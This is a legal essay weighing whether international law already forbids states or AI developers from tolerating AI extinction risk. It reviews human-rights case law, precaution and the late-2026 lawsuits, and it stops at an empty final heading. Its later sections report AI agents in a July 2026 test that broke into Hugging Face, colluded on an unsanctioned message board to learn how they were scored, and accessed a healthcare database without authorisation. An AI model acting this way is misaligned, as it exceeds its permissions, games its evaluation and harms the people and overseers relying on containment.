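# The legal case against the claim that AI extinction risk violates international law

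## The claim that international law already forbids the risk

AI extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. Some lawyers and campaigners argue that international law already forbids governments from tolerating that risk, or forbids developers (the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the people who run them) from creating it. Sceptics answer that international law has no such rule, or that any rule that exists is too weak to establish a violation.

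If international law already forbids the risk, campaigners can now accuse a government of a breach before a court or a UN body. Otherwise, they need governments to agree to new rules, including the governments that host the leading AI companies.

### Where international law comes from

The rules of international law come mainly from treaties, custom and general principles. A treaty binds the states that join it. Custom grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it can bind even states that have signed no treaty on the subject. General principles are broader ideas, such as good faith, found across national legal systems or in international law itself. Judges and scholars help identify the rules but don't make them.

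A state is responsible for a breach when an act or omission is attributable to it and conflicts with an obligation that binds it at the time. A private company's conduct is not ordinarily attributable to the state, so if a company in California builds a dangerous system, the United States is not responsible for building it. The United States may be responsible for failing to supervise the company, but only if a rule required it to do so. Most of the argument about governments is over whether such a rule exists.

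The two branches of international law that matter here are human-rights law, which puts duties on states, and international criminal law, which punishes individuals. The central human-rights treaty for this subject is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) of 1966, whose Article 6 protects the right to life. An expert body, the Human Rights Committee, monitors the ICCPR. Its interpretations carry weight but do not bind states as a court judgment would. In international criminal law, the Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court and defines the crimes it can try. A conviction requires proof of a mental element such as intent, so a government can violate the right to life through carelessness without anyone committing an international crime.

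### Three accusations

Someone who says that the race to build advanced AI "violates international law" may therefore mean any of three things.

One version of the claim is that states breach a duty to protect life when they fail to regulate AI developers. The main objection is that a state is at fault only for threats it knew of or should have known of, and the risk of extinction is too contested to count as foreseeable.

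The accusation may instead be that a company violates human rights by developing the system. The obvious objection is that human-rights treaties bind states, not companies.

The claim may instead be that executives are personally guilty of an international crime, usually crimes against humanity. To prove that charge, a prosecutor would have to show an attack on civilians and a guilty state of mind. The dispute over how likely extinction is matters here too, because it affects what an executive could have known.

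Another objection to the accusations against states and developers is that stretched readings weaken human-rights law for everyone else who relies on it. This objection concerns consequences, so it could be correct even if the stretched readings were legally tenable.

The accusation against states is much the strongest, and it has the most developed scholarship behind it.

### The argument from precaution and the right to life

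In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI because it might end humanity.

Druzin and colleagues write that most experts who warn of AI extinction consider its probability unclear and refuse to dismiss it, but do not call it probable. A 2022 survey they cite found that over a third of the researchers who answered thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks that scientists accept as possible but cannot put odds on, and threats whose existence scientists dispute. They place AI extinction in the third group. Their argument requires only that the probability is above zero and that the harm could not be undone.

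The legal part of the argument begins with the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Its best-known wording is in the Rio Declaration, adopted by states at the 1992 UN conference on environment and development. Druzin and colleagues trace the principle from there into agreements on public health, chemicals and biotechnology. They conclude that it is now a general principle of international law that reaches beyond the environment, though they cite authorities that disagree. They also quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who warned climate negotiators against waiting for conclusive proof in 1991, when the science of warming was less settled: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The parallel with AI is fair, because a government that waits until a system has escaped human control has waited too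 long to regulate it.

The argument works only if precaution requires states to act, rather than merely permitting them to. If it only permits action, a government that restricts AI on incomplete evidence has a defence if a trading partner complains, but a government that does nothing has broken no rule. To show that precaution is a duty, Druzin and colleagues rely heavily on a 2011 advisory opinion about deep-sea mining from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber tied precaution to due diligence, a standard that judges the care a state took, not whether harm occurred. It held that states sponsoring mining companies must take precautions once there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The risk of extinction from AI plausibly meets that low threshold. But the chamber was interpreting states' duties under a detailed regime for the seabed, and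 AI has no such regime.

John McGinnis, an American law professor, has argued on economic grounds that AI's benefits are certain and its existential dangers are not, so regulation aimed at the dangers should wait until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that, under the Rio text's phrase "cost-effective measures", states should choose the cheapest adequate protection but don't have to show that it is worth its cost. They add that Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. This is a good answer to McGinnis, but it does less for the legal claim, because Sunstein was advising regulators on what would be wise, and an unwise policy can still be lawful.

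The last part of the argument moves from precaution to human rights for two reasons. The first is tactical, since it is hard to find a tribunal with jurisdiction over precaution in general, whereas human-rights law already has courts and committees that hear complaints. The second is that the right to life includes a duty to protect, which requires states to take reasonable steps against threats to life, even from private parties. In General Comment 36, its 2018 interpretation of the right to life, the Human Rights Committee called this a duty of due diligence towards "reasonably foreseeable threats" and added that a state can breach it even if nobody dies. The Committee also endorsed precaution, but in a passage about the environment and climate change. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights linked precaution to the right to life in 2017, also for environmental damage.

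The authorities cover only the environment, so Druzin and colleagues have to extend them to AI. They rely on the principle that courts should interpret rights so that the protection works in practice. They argue that a right to life that applied only once a threat was certain would be useless against a threat that allows no second attempt, so the duty must include precaution wherever a danger to life is grave and large in scale, even if it is uncertain. The reasoning is respectable, and human-rights courts do reason this way, but it is still a proposal about how the law should be read. Druzin and colleagues themselves say that the international human-rights system "has yet to grapple with" AI as an existential risk.

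The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of dangerous activities, and Druzin and colleagues apply that list to AI. They do not accuse any state of a breach, although they come close when they observe that existing measures, including the European Union's AI Act, do not address extinction. They also do not say what the regulation should contain, which matters to a sceptic. A government with no rules at all for dangerous AI would breach any version of the duty to regulate, but once it has some rules, an accuser has to say how much is enough.

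### The case against the United States

The same reasoning supports a case against the United States, which ratified the ICCPR in 1992 and hosts many of the leading developers. The Human Rights Committee interprets a state's duty to protect life as covering the activities of companies based there, and as extending to people abroad whose lives those activities foreseeably endanger. The US government could hardly claim that it did not know of the threat, because the White House's 2023 update of its national strategy for AI research listed "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work) among long-term risks. On this argument, the government may be in breach of Article 6 if it knew of the threat and set up no system for licensing and supervising AI development.

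The official document is the strongest evidence for this argument because it comes from the accused. But it proves only that officials had the risk in mind, not that they thought it likely or near, or that they should have. The United States has also disputed the Committee's view that the duty extends to people abroad and to the conduct of private companies. A state cannot escape a treaty by disagreeing with it, but the Committee's readings are not binding judgments, so the US objection is still a viable legal argument.

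Individuals cannot bring the case to the Committee, because the United States never joined the protocol that would let them. Another state could, because the United States has accepted the Committee's competence over complaints between states. Even if that state won, the Committee could only make recommendations. Supporters of the argument mostly hope for embarrassment and publicity, which they might well get without proving a breach.

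### What the recent warnings ask for

In September 2026 senior figures in international law began to speak about AI in terms that sound close to these accusations. But someone who doubts that the law is being broken could agree with most of what they said.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that he shared the worry of many people in the AI industry that the most advanced systems might become "an existential risk to humanity". The Council is a body of governments, separate from the Human Rights Committee. In *HRC63*, Türk (2026) called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety, agreed red lines among the countries that host AI and supply its makers, and independent verification. He promised to write to the companies and urge them to reduce the risks within their control. He did not accuse any state or company of breaking the law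 in the passage on AI, though elsewhere in the speech he spoke of violations by Israel and Hezbollah that his office was investigating. It is also unclear whether he meant extinction by "existential". Farge reported for Reuters, in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*, that his office listed disruptions to services, communications and democratic systems among the risks.

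Türk went further a week later, in an open letter of 14 September reported in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He wrote that the few states hosting frontier companies have "a particular obligation" to make those companies act responsibly and to hold them accountable, and he counted the right to life among the rights that unchecked AI development threatens. Of the September statements, this comes closest to accusing states of breaking the law, since a state can breach an obligation that already exists. But saying that rights are under threat is a weaker charge than saying that a state has violated them, and the remedy Türk asked for was more regulation. His office clearly thinks that existing human-rights law applies to AI. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describes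 a report the office published in June on states' obligations at every stage of an AI system's life. A sceptic can also agree that human-rights law applies to AI, because that doesn't settle what the law requires of a state faced with a disputed chance of extinction.

Two days after Türk's letter, Harold Hongju Koh, a former Legal Adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton published the essay *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026). Its summary line presents the warnings of technology executives as a demand for "urgent international legal efforts to regulate" AI. This is a call for work to begin, which does not depend on anyone already being in breach.

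Jon Truby, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI law at the National University of Singapore, relies more on existing rules. In an op-ed for *TIME*, which his institute summarises in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, he argues that due diligence, the prevention of harm across borders and the protection of life all support coordinated action before a crisis. He wants a UN-backed emergency plan with warning signs, triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communicating with an escaped system. He cites existing law as a reason to create these new arrangements, and the summary contains no claim that any state is violating that law today.

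Existing law may still impose relevant duties, since states often write new treaties to spell out duties they already have. But the accusation of a present breach needs its own legal argument, because these authorities support it less than their alarm might suggest.

### How much the sceptic has to show

The stronger of two sceptical positions holds that nothing in treaties, custom or general principles forbids a state to tolerate extinction risk from AI, or a company to create it. The absence of a treaty on the subject is a bad argument for this position, because general rules regularly apply to new things. As contributors to Just Security, an online law forum, point out, the International Court of Justice has held that the rules on the use of force cover all weapons, whatever the technology behind them. The strong sceptic has to show that the right to life, properly read, does not cover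 this particular danger, which is hard because the duty to protect life already covers industrial accidents and disease.

On the moderate form of the argument, the right to life may well require governments to do something about AI, but no one can yet establish a breach. An accuser has to prove that the duty binds the state, what it required at the time, and that the state did less, and doubt about any of these defeats the accusation. Druzin and colleagues want to make this easier for accusers by requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, but they concede that shifting the burden of proof this way lacks sufficient international support. They also cite the International Court of Justice's 2010 judgment on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, which held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty in that case.

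When the claim is about states, then, the moderate form of the objection is the hardest to answer. The strong form is more likely to succeed when the claim is about developers, at least within human-rights law. Even Druzin and colleagues accept that private actors are currently "under no legal obligation" in that body of law to take precautions against AI as an existential threat.

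## Whether a disputed probability is a foreseeable threat

How far scientific disagreement about AI extinction excuses governments depends on how much of it the legal tests for foreseeability allow.

### What a state must foresee

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* sets the looser of two tests, which covers "reasonably foreseeable threats". The Committee sets no minimum probability and does not require the threat to be imminent. A state does not have to take measures that would impose "disproportionate burdens" on it, and if the people at risk live abroad, the effect on their lives must also be "direct".

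The European Court of Human Rights set a stricter test in Osman v United Kingdom (1998). In 1988, a schoolteacher obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. The Court held that a state is at fault if its authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person from someone else's crime, and failed to take steps that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The Court rejected the British government's argument that the family had to prove gross negligence, but the family still lost because the Court could find no point at which the police should have realised that the Osmans' lives were in danger.

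The European Convention on Human Rights, under which Osman was decided, does not bind the United States. But the Committee cites Osman in the notes to General Comment 36, so the case carries some weight under the ICCPR too. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes the English judge Lord Phillips, who described the Osman threshold as "a very high degree of risk". He thought a much lower risk could engage the right to life when the authorities themselves were planning the dangerous act, which would matter if a government built advanced AI itself.

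### Why the size of the harm is not enough

Courts applying these tests do not weigh a risk by multiplying its probability by its harm. Someone who did would count a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people as 80 million expected deaths, an emergency on the scale of a world war.

If the police learn that a man has a 50% chance of killing his neighbour tonight, they plainly have a duty to act, though the expected loss is only half a life. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone has an expected loss of 8,000 lives, 16,000 times as many, yet a court would very probably find no "real and immediate risk". The judges in Osman explained that "not every claimed risk to life" can create a duty, since police forces have limited resources and suspects have rights. If a large enough harm could make up for any improbability, anyone could put the state under an obligation by imagining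 a big enough disaster.

The size of the harm matters once a threat is real enough to trigger the duty. A state must then take the care that the seriousness of the danger warrants, and a burden that would be disproportionate to protect one life may be reasonable to protect 8 billion. Neither body has said that a 1% probability is too low to trigger the duty. An inspector who learned that an occupied tower had a 1% chance of collapsing this year would close it, and any sensible court would consider that risk real.

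The sceptic's better argument is that nobody can establish the probability of extinction, because a low probability alone would not defeat the claim. For dangerous activities, the European Court of Human Rights requires a "real and imminent" risk, and by "real" it means serious, genuine and "sufficiently ascertainable". A 1% chance of extinction that comes from averaging researchers' hunches may not meet that standard, although a 1% chance of collapse that comes from an engineer's survey does.

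The law on harm across borders helps accusers more on this point than any of the human-rights cases do. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted draft articles on preventing transboundary harm, which define the relevant risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm. However, the articles are not a treaty, and they cover only the physical consequences of an activity.

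### Missiles, nuclear tests and maize

The UN Human Rights Committee has repeatedly rejected complaints about disasters that had not happened. In *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993), 6,588 Dutch citizens objected to their government's agreement to host 48 nuclear-armed cruise missiles, which they said would make the base a target. A US–Soviet treaty meant the missiles never arrived. The Committee accepted that thousands of people may complain together, but it required each of them to show an existing or imminent violation of their own right to life, and none had done so. It reached the same conclusion in *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006), although the applicants argued that it should judge imminence differently when the threat was nuclear destruction.

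The UN Human Rights Committee's *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996) is more useful to a sceptic about AI because it involved a scientific dispute. Two residents of Tahiti complained about French underground nuclear tests on Pacific atolls. They feared radiation and worried that more tests would crack the atolls, making a catastrophic accident more likely. The Committee called the claim about cracking "highly controversial even in concerned scientific circles" and said it could not determine whether the claim was correct. The Committee could say much the same about AI extinction today. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then filtered cases for the European Court, also rejected a complaint about the tests. According to European Sources Online, it ruled that "mere suspicion or conjecture" was not enough and declined to judge the scientific reports.

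In the UN Human Rights Committee's *André Brun v. France* (2006), the danger came from a private company's new technology, as it does with AI. The French government had authorised the company to grow genetically modified maize in an open field, and a French court had convicted André Brun of helping to destroy the crop. Brun invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that the long-term risks were not yet known. The Committee found no actual or imminent threat to Brun himself.

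All four decisions concern who may complain. The Committee held that the applicants were not "victims", so it never decided whether the Netherlands or France had done enough to protect life. In the missile and atoll cases it even repeated its view that nuclear weapons are among the greatest threats to the right to life. The one ICCPR complaints procedure open against the United States is for complaints by other states, which would not have to show that they were victims. But the Committee would still face the problem in Bordes of deciding whether a scientifically controversial threat was real.

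### The collider cases

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, also went to court over a possible threat to the Earth, fearing that the machine would create a black hole. Their early lawsuits failed for reasons unrelated to safety. CERN has immunity from the courts of its member states, and a court in Hawaii found that it lacked jurisdiction (MIT Technology Review, *the case of the collider and the great black hole*, 2010). No court had reached the merits when Johnson surveyed the litigation in *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

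Two rulings in 2010 came closer. In the United States, the plaintiff, Walter Wagner, lost his appeal partly because he had not shown a "credible threat of harm", as Calamia (2010) reported in *Judge*. Germany's Constitutional Court refused to hear the case of a citizen who wanted her government to act against the experiments. It held that she had to explain coherently how the feared damage could come about, even if that damage was the destruction of the Earth.

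The German ruling is the clearest judicial answer to the expected-value argument, but it weakens the case about AI less than it may seem to. Physicists overwhelmingly thought the collider was safe, with good reason, because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. AI developers have no such natural experiment to cite, and some of the loudest warnings come from them. According to Physics World, the American law professor Eric Johnson argued that courts must be willing to stop a potentially cataclysmic experiment. He said they could do so by applying workable criteria, although he acknowledged that frivolous objectors might try to manipulate them.

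### Pollution and climate change

Accusers have stronger support in recent environmental cases, especially the European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades, criminal gangs and businesses had dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in an area around Naples and Caserta where 2.9 million people live. Italy argued that nobody had proved a link between the waste and any particular applicant's illness. The Court held that the applicants did not need to prove one, because living for years amid pollution they could not avoid was enough to make the risk to their lives real and imminent. It found that Italy had violated the right to life by responding too slowly.

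Some of the Court's reasoning applies well to AI. Studies published in 2004 and 2005 had not established that the dumping caused disease, but the Court considered that they raised "credible prima facie concerns" that called for urgent research. It added that a state must not be able to escape its duty by citing uncertainty that remained because the state itself had failed to investigate. On that logic, a government that never examines the most capable AI systems could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody has proved them dangerous.

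Sceptics reply that the case rested on measured harm, and they are largely right. Italy did not dispute that dioxins and heavy metals endanger life, and its parliament had known of rising cancer rates since 1996. The Court invoked precaution only after noting that "the general risk had been known for a long time", and it excused uncertainty only about what the pollution had done to each applicant. With AI, people dispute whether the general risk exists. Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, welcomes the judgment but calls it an extension of existing doctrine, "not a revolution", and notes that the Court was reviewing decades of past inaction. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025) uses the same line of cases to argue that people exposed to French nuclear fallout need not prove a specific illness. That argument would help people like the Tahitian applicants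 with their complaint about radiation, but not with their fear that the atolls would crack.

The European Court's climate judgment, Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland (2024), concerned a danger that lies mostly in the future. An association of older Swiss women persuaded the Court that Switzerland's weak climate policy violated the right to private and family life. As Heri explains, the Court then saw no need to examine the right to life. The Court made an exception to let the association sue on its members' behalf, because climate change is a common concern of humankind and its burdens fall on later generations. In Cannavacciuolo, it refused to extend that exception to pollution. Campaigners could fairly say that extinction is a common concern of humankind if anything is, but they would be asking the Court for a second exception.

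In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that customary law obliges states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that climate change can impair human rights, including the right to life. For the science, the court relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments approve the panel's summaries line by line, so they could hardly deny knowing their contents. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review whose advisory panel some thirty governments helped to appoint. Its first full edition, in January 2025, recorded expert views on losing control of AI that ranged from implausible to likely. A court could use the report to show that governments knew experts disagreed, but not to settle which experts are right.

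### Whether precaution is binding law

Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution fills this gap because it calls for states to act before the science is settled. None of the courts has gone that far. The International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other obligations. In its 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the law of the sea tribunal's chamber saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which implies that the process was unfinished. The European Court applied precaution to a danger that everyone already accepted. General Comment 36 says only that states should "pay due regard" to it. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact legal contours "remain debated".

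The Committee was much stricter about autonomous weapons. In the same document, it says that states should not develop and operate such weapons, which lack human compassion and judgment, unless someone has first established that their use complies with the right to life. This is a strong form of precaution. An accuser can fairly ask why an AI system that might kill everyone deserves less caution, but the Committee confined the rule to weapons. As the law stands, precaution can raise the level of care a state owes once it has a duty to act. The claim that precaution also creates that duty when scientists dispute whether the danger exists is still only an argument.

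### The facts in late 2026

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Kraus replies that the thesis "remains unproven" because nobody knows how hard it is to give such a system goals that humans can live with, whether a hostile system would defeat humanity, or how society will change before one exists. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say when the danger will arrive, which makes it harder to meet a legal test that requires a threat to be near in time. But Kraus does not think the sceptics have won the argument either, and he writes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

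According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk. A court could take this as a sign that informed insiders regard the danger as serious, but it could not treat the figure as a measurement, because it isn't based on a record of past cases.

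Incidents are better evidence than probability estimates. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. The incident was far less serious than extinction, but it shows that a leading developer failed to contain its own systems. Its legal value resembles that of the early studies in Campania, which did not prove the feared harm but gave the authorities good reason to investigate further.

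Both sides could cite METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. A government could rely on that judgment, much as the police in Osman relied on a psychiatrist who had examined the teacher three times and found no mental illness. But METR based its view mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A government that relies on METR's judgment will therefore have to keep checking whether it still holds as the models get more capable.

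### Whether governments knew

On 23 September 2026 the heads of two leading AI developers warned the UN Security Council about the dangers of AI. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Governments on the Council can therefore no longer claim that they have never heard of the danger.

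However, hearing a warning is not the same as knowing of a real risk. The Osman family said that the teacher had revealed murderous intentions on three occasions. The Court replied that his remarks did not point to the Osmans and that the police could not have known from them that the family was in danger. Amodei and Altman made clear who is at risk, but they spoke of what could happen and gave no date. They also have commercial reasons to present their products as powerful, though it is hard to see what they gain by asking for regulation on the ground that those products might be disastrous.

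Officials' replies may be stronger evidence, because officials speak for the states that an accuser would have to name. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that technology executives were saying that preventing disaster could not be left to them. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said. Britain would now struggle to argue in Strasbourg that the danger was too speculative to notice. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, conceded much less. AsiaOne reports his view that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or to constrain it with new global governance. That is a disagreement about policy and does not amount to an admission about how likely the danger is. It also leaves open whether the United States should supervise its developers under its own laws.

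A charge that a government failed to prevent a real and immediate threat of extinction would therefore probably fail on the evidence of late 2026. It would be harder to dismiss a charge that a government had made no serious effort to find out how great the threat is. In Cannavacciuolo the Court put the duty to assess the problem ahead of the duty to manage any risk the assessment revealed, and scientific disagreement is a poor excuse for not investigating. Britain could answer that it funds an AI Security Institute to test advanced models. An accuser would then have to show that the testing was inadequate, which is a much narrower complaint than that Britain is tolerating a threat of extinction.

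## Whether human-rights treaties reach developers, and the cost of stretching them

The simplest objection to the claim that developers are breaking international law is that companies do not join human-rights treaties. An accuser can claim that Britain is in breach of the ICCPR because Britain joined it, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not parties to the treaty.

### The text of the treaties

Under Article 2 of the ICCPR, "each State Party" undertakes to respect the rights in the treaty and to ensure them to people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee stated in *General Comment No. 31* (2004) that these obligations have no "direct horizontal effect", so one private party cannot enforce the treaty against another. The Committee added that the treaty is no substitute for domestic criminal or civil law, so someone endangered by a company would look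 to domestic law for a remedy.

Neither the preamble nor Article 5 of the ICCPR imposes duties on developers, although both mention private actors. The preamble refers to individuals' duties to one another, but a preamble does not create obligations on its own. Article 5 denies any "State, group or person" a right to do things aimed at destroying other people's rights. This only stops people from using the treaty to justify such acts, and no developer argues that the ICCPR entitles it to endanger humanity.

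Customary international law gives accusers a better argument than treaties do. In Nevsun Resources v. Araya (2020), Canada's Supreme Court let Eritrean workers proceed with a suit against a Canadian mining company for breaches of customary law, including slavery and forced labour. The majority was not persuaded that companies are plainly exempt from such claims. But the parties settled before trial, and the case concerned prohibitions that practically every state accepts. No comparable customary rule forbids companies from creating a risk, even a very large one.

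The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address companies directly. Under them, a company has a responsibility to find out how its activities might harm people and to prevent that harm, starting with whatever is most severe or could not be remedied later, which would put extinction first. But John Ruggie, who drafted the principles, deliberately gave states a "duty" and companies a "responsibility". The text also states that it creates no new obligations in international law, so a developer does not break a treaty by ignoring the principles.

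A binding treaty on business and human rights has been under negotiation since 2014. The twelfth round of talks opened in Geneva on 12 October 2026, according to the Austrian campaign groups Südwind and NeSoVe in *UN-Verhandlungen zu Wirtschaft und Menschenrechten* (2026). The first eleven rounds produced no agreed text. The drafts published up to 2023 would also have worked through states, by requiring them to pass laws governing companies, so a treaty on that model would not bind a developer directly.

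Domestic courts can still apply human-rights standards to companies. In November 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague held that Shell has a duty of care under Dutch law to limit its emissions, and it drew on human rights and the Guiding Principles to define that duty. It refused to order a specific cut because it could not determine what percentage the duty required of one company. A Dutch judge could reason the same way about an AI developer, but the developer would then be in breach of Dutch tort law, rather than the international law that campaigners invoke.

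### What states owe instead

Accusers can concede all of this and instead accuse governments, which have a duty to protect life against private threats. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 gives mundane examples of this duty. States must continuously supervise private hospitals, transport companies and security firms. They must set legal procedures, backed by institutional safeguards, for activities that may kill people, such as giving patients new drugs. They should also, where necessary, have disaster plans for radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks". Adding AI laboratories to this list would be a small extension, provided that the threat they pose counts as foreseeable.

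Even on this reply, the duty belongs to the state, so the developer still breaks no human-rights treaty by building the system. The state need only take reasonable measures that do not burden it disproportionately, and it may choose among "any appropriate laws or other measures". It could license developers, inspect them, make them liable for accidents or limit the computing power they use. The duty does not automatically require a ban. The Committee asks for a prohibition when it wants one, and in the same document it called on states to stop developing and testing weapons of mass destruction and to destroy their stocks.

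An accuser could still justify a ban by showing that nothing less would work and that the burden of stopping is proportionate. If nobody knows how to control the systems that developers are about to build, inspecting the laboratories will not make those systems safe. This argument is valid, but its technical premise is disputed.

The Guiding Principles weaken the accusers' case on people abroad. Their commentary states that human-rights law generally allows states to regulate what their companies do in other countries but does not require it. The UN Human Rights Committee took a broader view seven years later, on rather thin precedent. At a meeting in July 2017, its rapporteur for the draft, Yuval Shany, discussed the test that a state's activities must affect people abroad in a "direct, significant and foreseeable manner". He acknowledged that this phrase did not appear in the Committee's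 earlier findings on the United States, which the draft cited in a footnote. The phrase appeared only elsewhere in the draft.

The dispute about people abroad matters less for extinction, however, than for a mine or an oil spill. A system that killed everyone would also kill the people in the United States, who are within US territory on any reading of the treaty, so an accuser does not need to complain on behalf of people abroad.

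### The positions of the United States and China

The more damaging US objection is that the duty to protect does not exist. The US State Department's *Fifth periodic report submitted by the United States of America* (2021) denies that the ICCPR obliges states to exercise due diligence against foreseeable threats from private parties, and finds no support for such a duty in the treaty's text or negotiating history. If this is right, the accusers' main reply fails for the United States.

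The US reading, that the treaty does not require states to protect people from private conduct, is probably wrong. Article 6 requires the law to protect the right to life, and laws against murder mostly protect people from private killers. The European and Inter-American courts have found the same duty in their own treaties. The State Department was responding to questions about gun violence, domestic violence and human trafficking, which it said mainly concerned private conduct. A sceptic who adopts the US reading to keep AI out of the treaty must also accept that the treaty does not require states to protect people from those harms.

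The US argument about territory has more support in the text. Article 2 refers to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States takes the "and" literally. Under this reading, a state owes nothing under the treaty to people outside its borders. The Obama administration kept to this position in *Observations of the United States of America* (US Government, 2014), although a US State Department legal memo (2014) had already noted that the International Court of Justice, the Committee and several close allies had questioned it.

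Harold Koh wrote that memo in 2010, when he was the department's Legal Adviser. He concluded that a state must respect rights wherever it exercises effective control, but must ensure them, which includes protecting people from private parties, only within its own territory. He drew this limit because states should not intrude on one another's sovereignty. The United States would not intrude on another state's sovereignty by inspecting a laboratory in San Francisco, so Koh's reasoning gives it little excuse for leaving its developers alone.

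In its *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report* (2023), the UN Human Rights Committee again asked the United States to reconsider its position that the ICCPR does not apply outside US territory, and to consider accepting complaints from individuals. The State Department had already written that it was not considering accepting such complaints. An article on Just Security argues that the US denies only that treaties such as the ICCPR apply abroad, and accepts that customary human-rights law can. That probably helps the family of someone killed in a drone strike more than it helps someone arguing that AI extinction risk violates international law, because the clearest customary rule forbids states to kill people arbitrarily.

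China signed the ICCPR on 5 October 1998, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Signing of the International Convention on Civil and Political Rights*, but has not ratified it. Human Rights in China explains in *UN Treaty Bodies and China* that signing does not bind China to the treaty's specific provisions, although China must not defeat the treaty's purpose. Letting companies build advanced AI hardly defeats that purpose.

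An accuser would have a stronger case against China under the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which China has ratified. Article 6 recognises every child's right to life and requires states to ensure children's survival as far as possible. But the United States is the only UN member that has not ratified it, so an accuser would need a different treaty for each of the two leading AI states.

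### The November 2026 lawsuits

Four American nonprofits relied on domestic law when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on 12 November 2026. Public Citizen, one of the four, announced the suit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs filed Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* in a California state court in San Francisco. They allege that the companies themselves put intolerably high odds on disasters that include "the deaths of literally every human being on the planet". As evidence, they quote executives' warnings and Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

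The plaintiffs' allegation is about extinction risk, but they are suing under a California statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It lets them sue the developers directly, in a court that can order the developers to stop. However, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, and a future extinction has not yet caused anyone such a loss. That may be one reason the complaint opens with harm that has already happened: the July attack by OpenAI's agents, followed by unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

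California sued OpenAI four days later. The state alleged that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). California could not have based a claim like this on the ICCPR. When the United States ratified the treaty, it declared the main articles "not self-executing", so nobody can enforce them in American courts unless Congress legislates.

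A sceptic can fairly point out that lawyers who badly wanted to stop the developers chose a consumer-protection statute over international law. But the suits affect the case against the US government, because the Committee expects states to protect people through their domestic law. If California's courts can restrain a dangerous developer, the United States has part of the legal framework that the duty to protect requires. Accusers will have better evidence that the framework is missing if judges dismiss the cases because no statute covers the risk.

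### Whether wider readings weaken human-rights law

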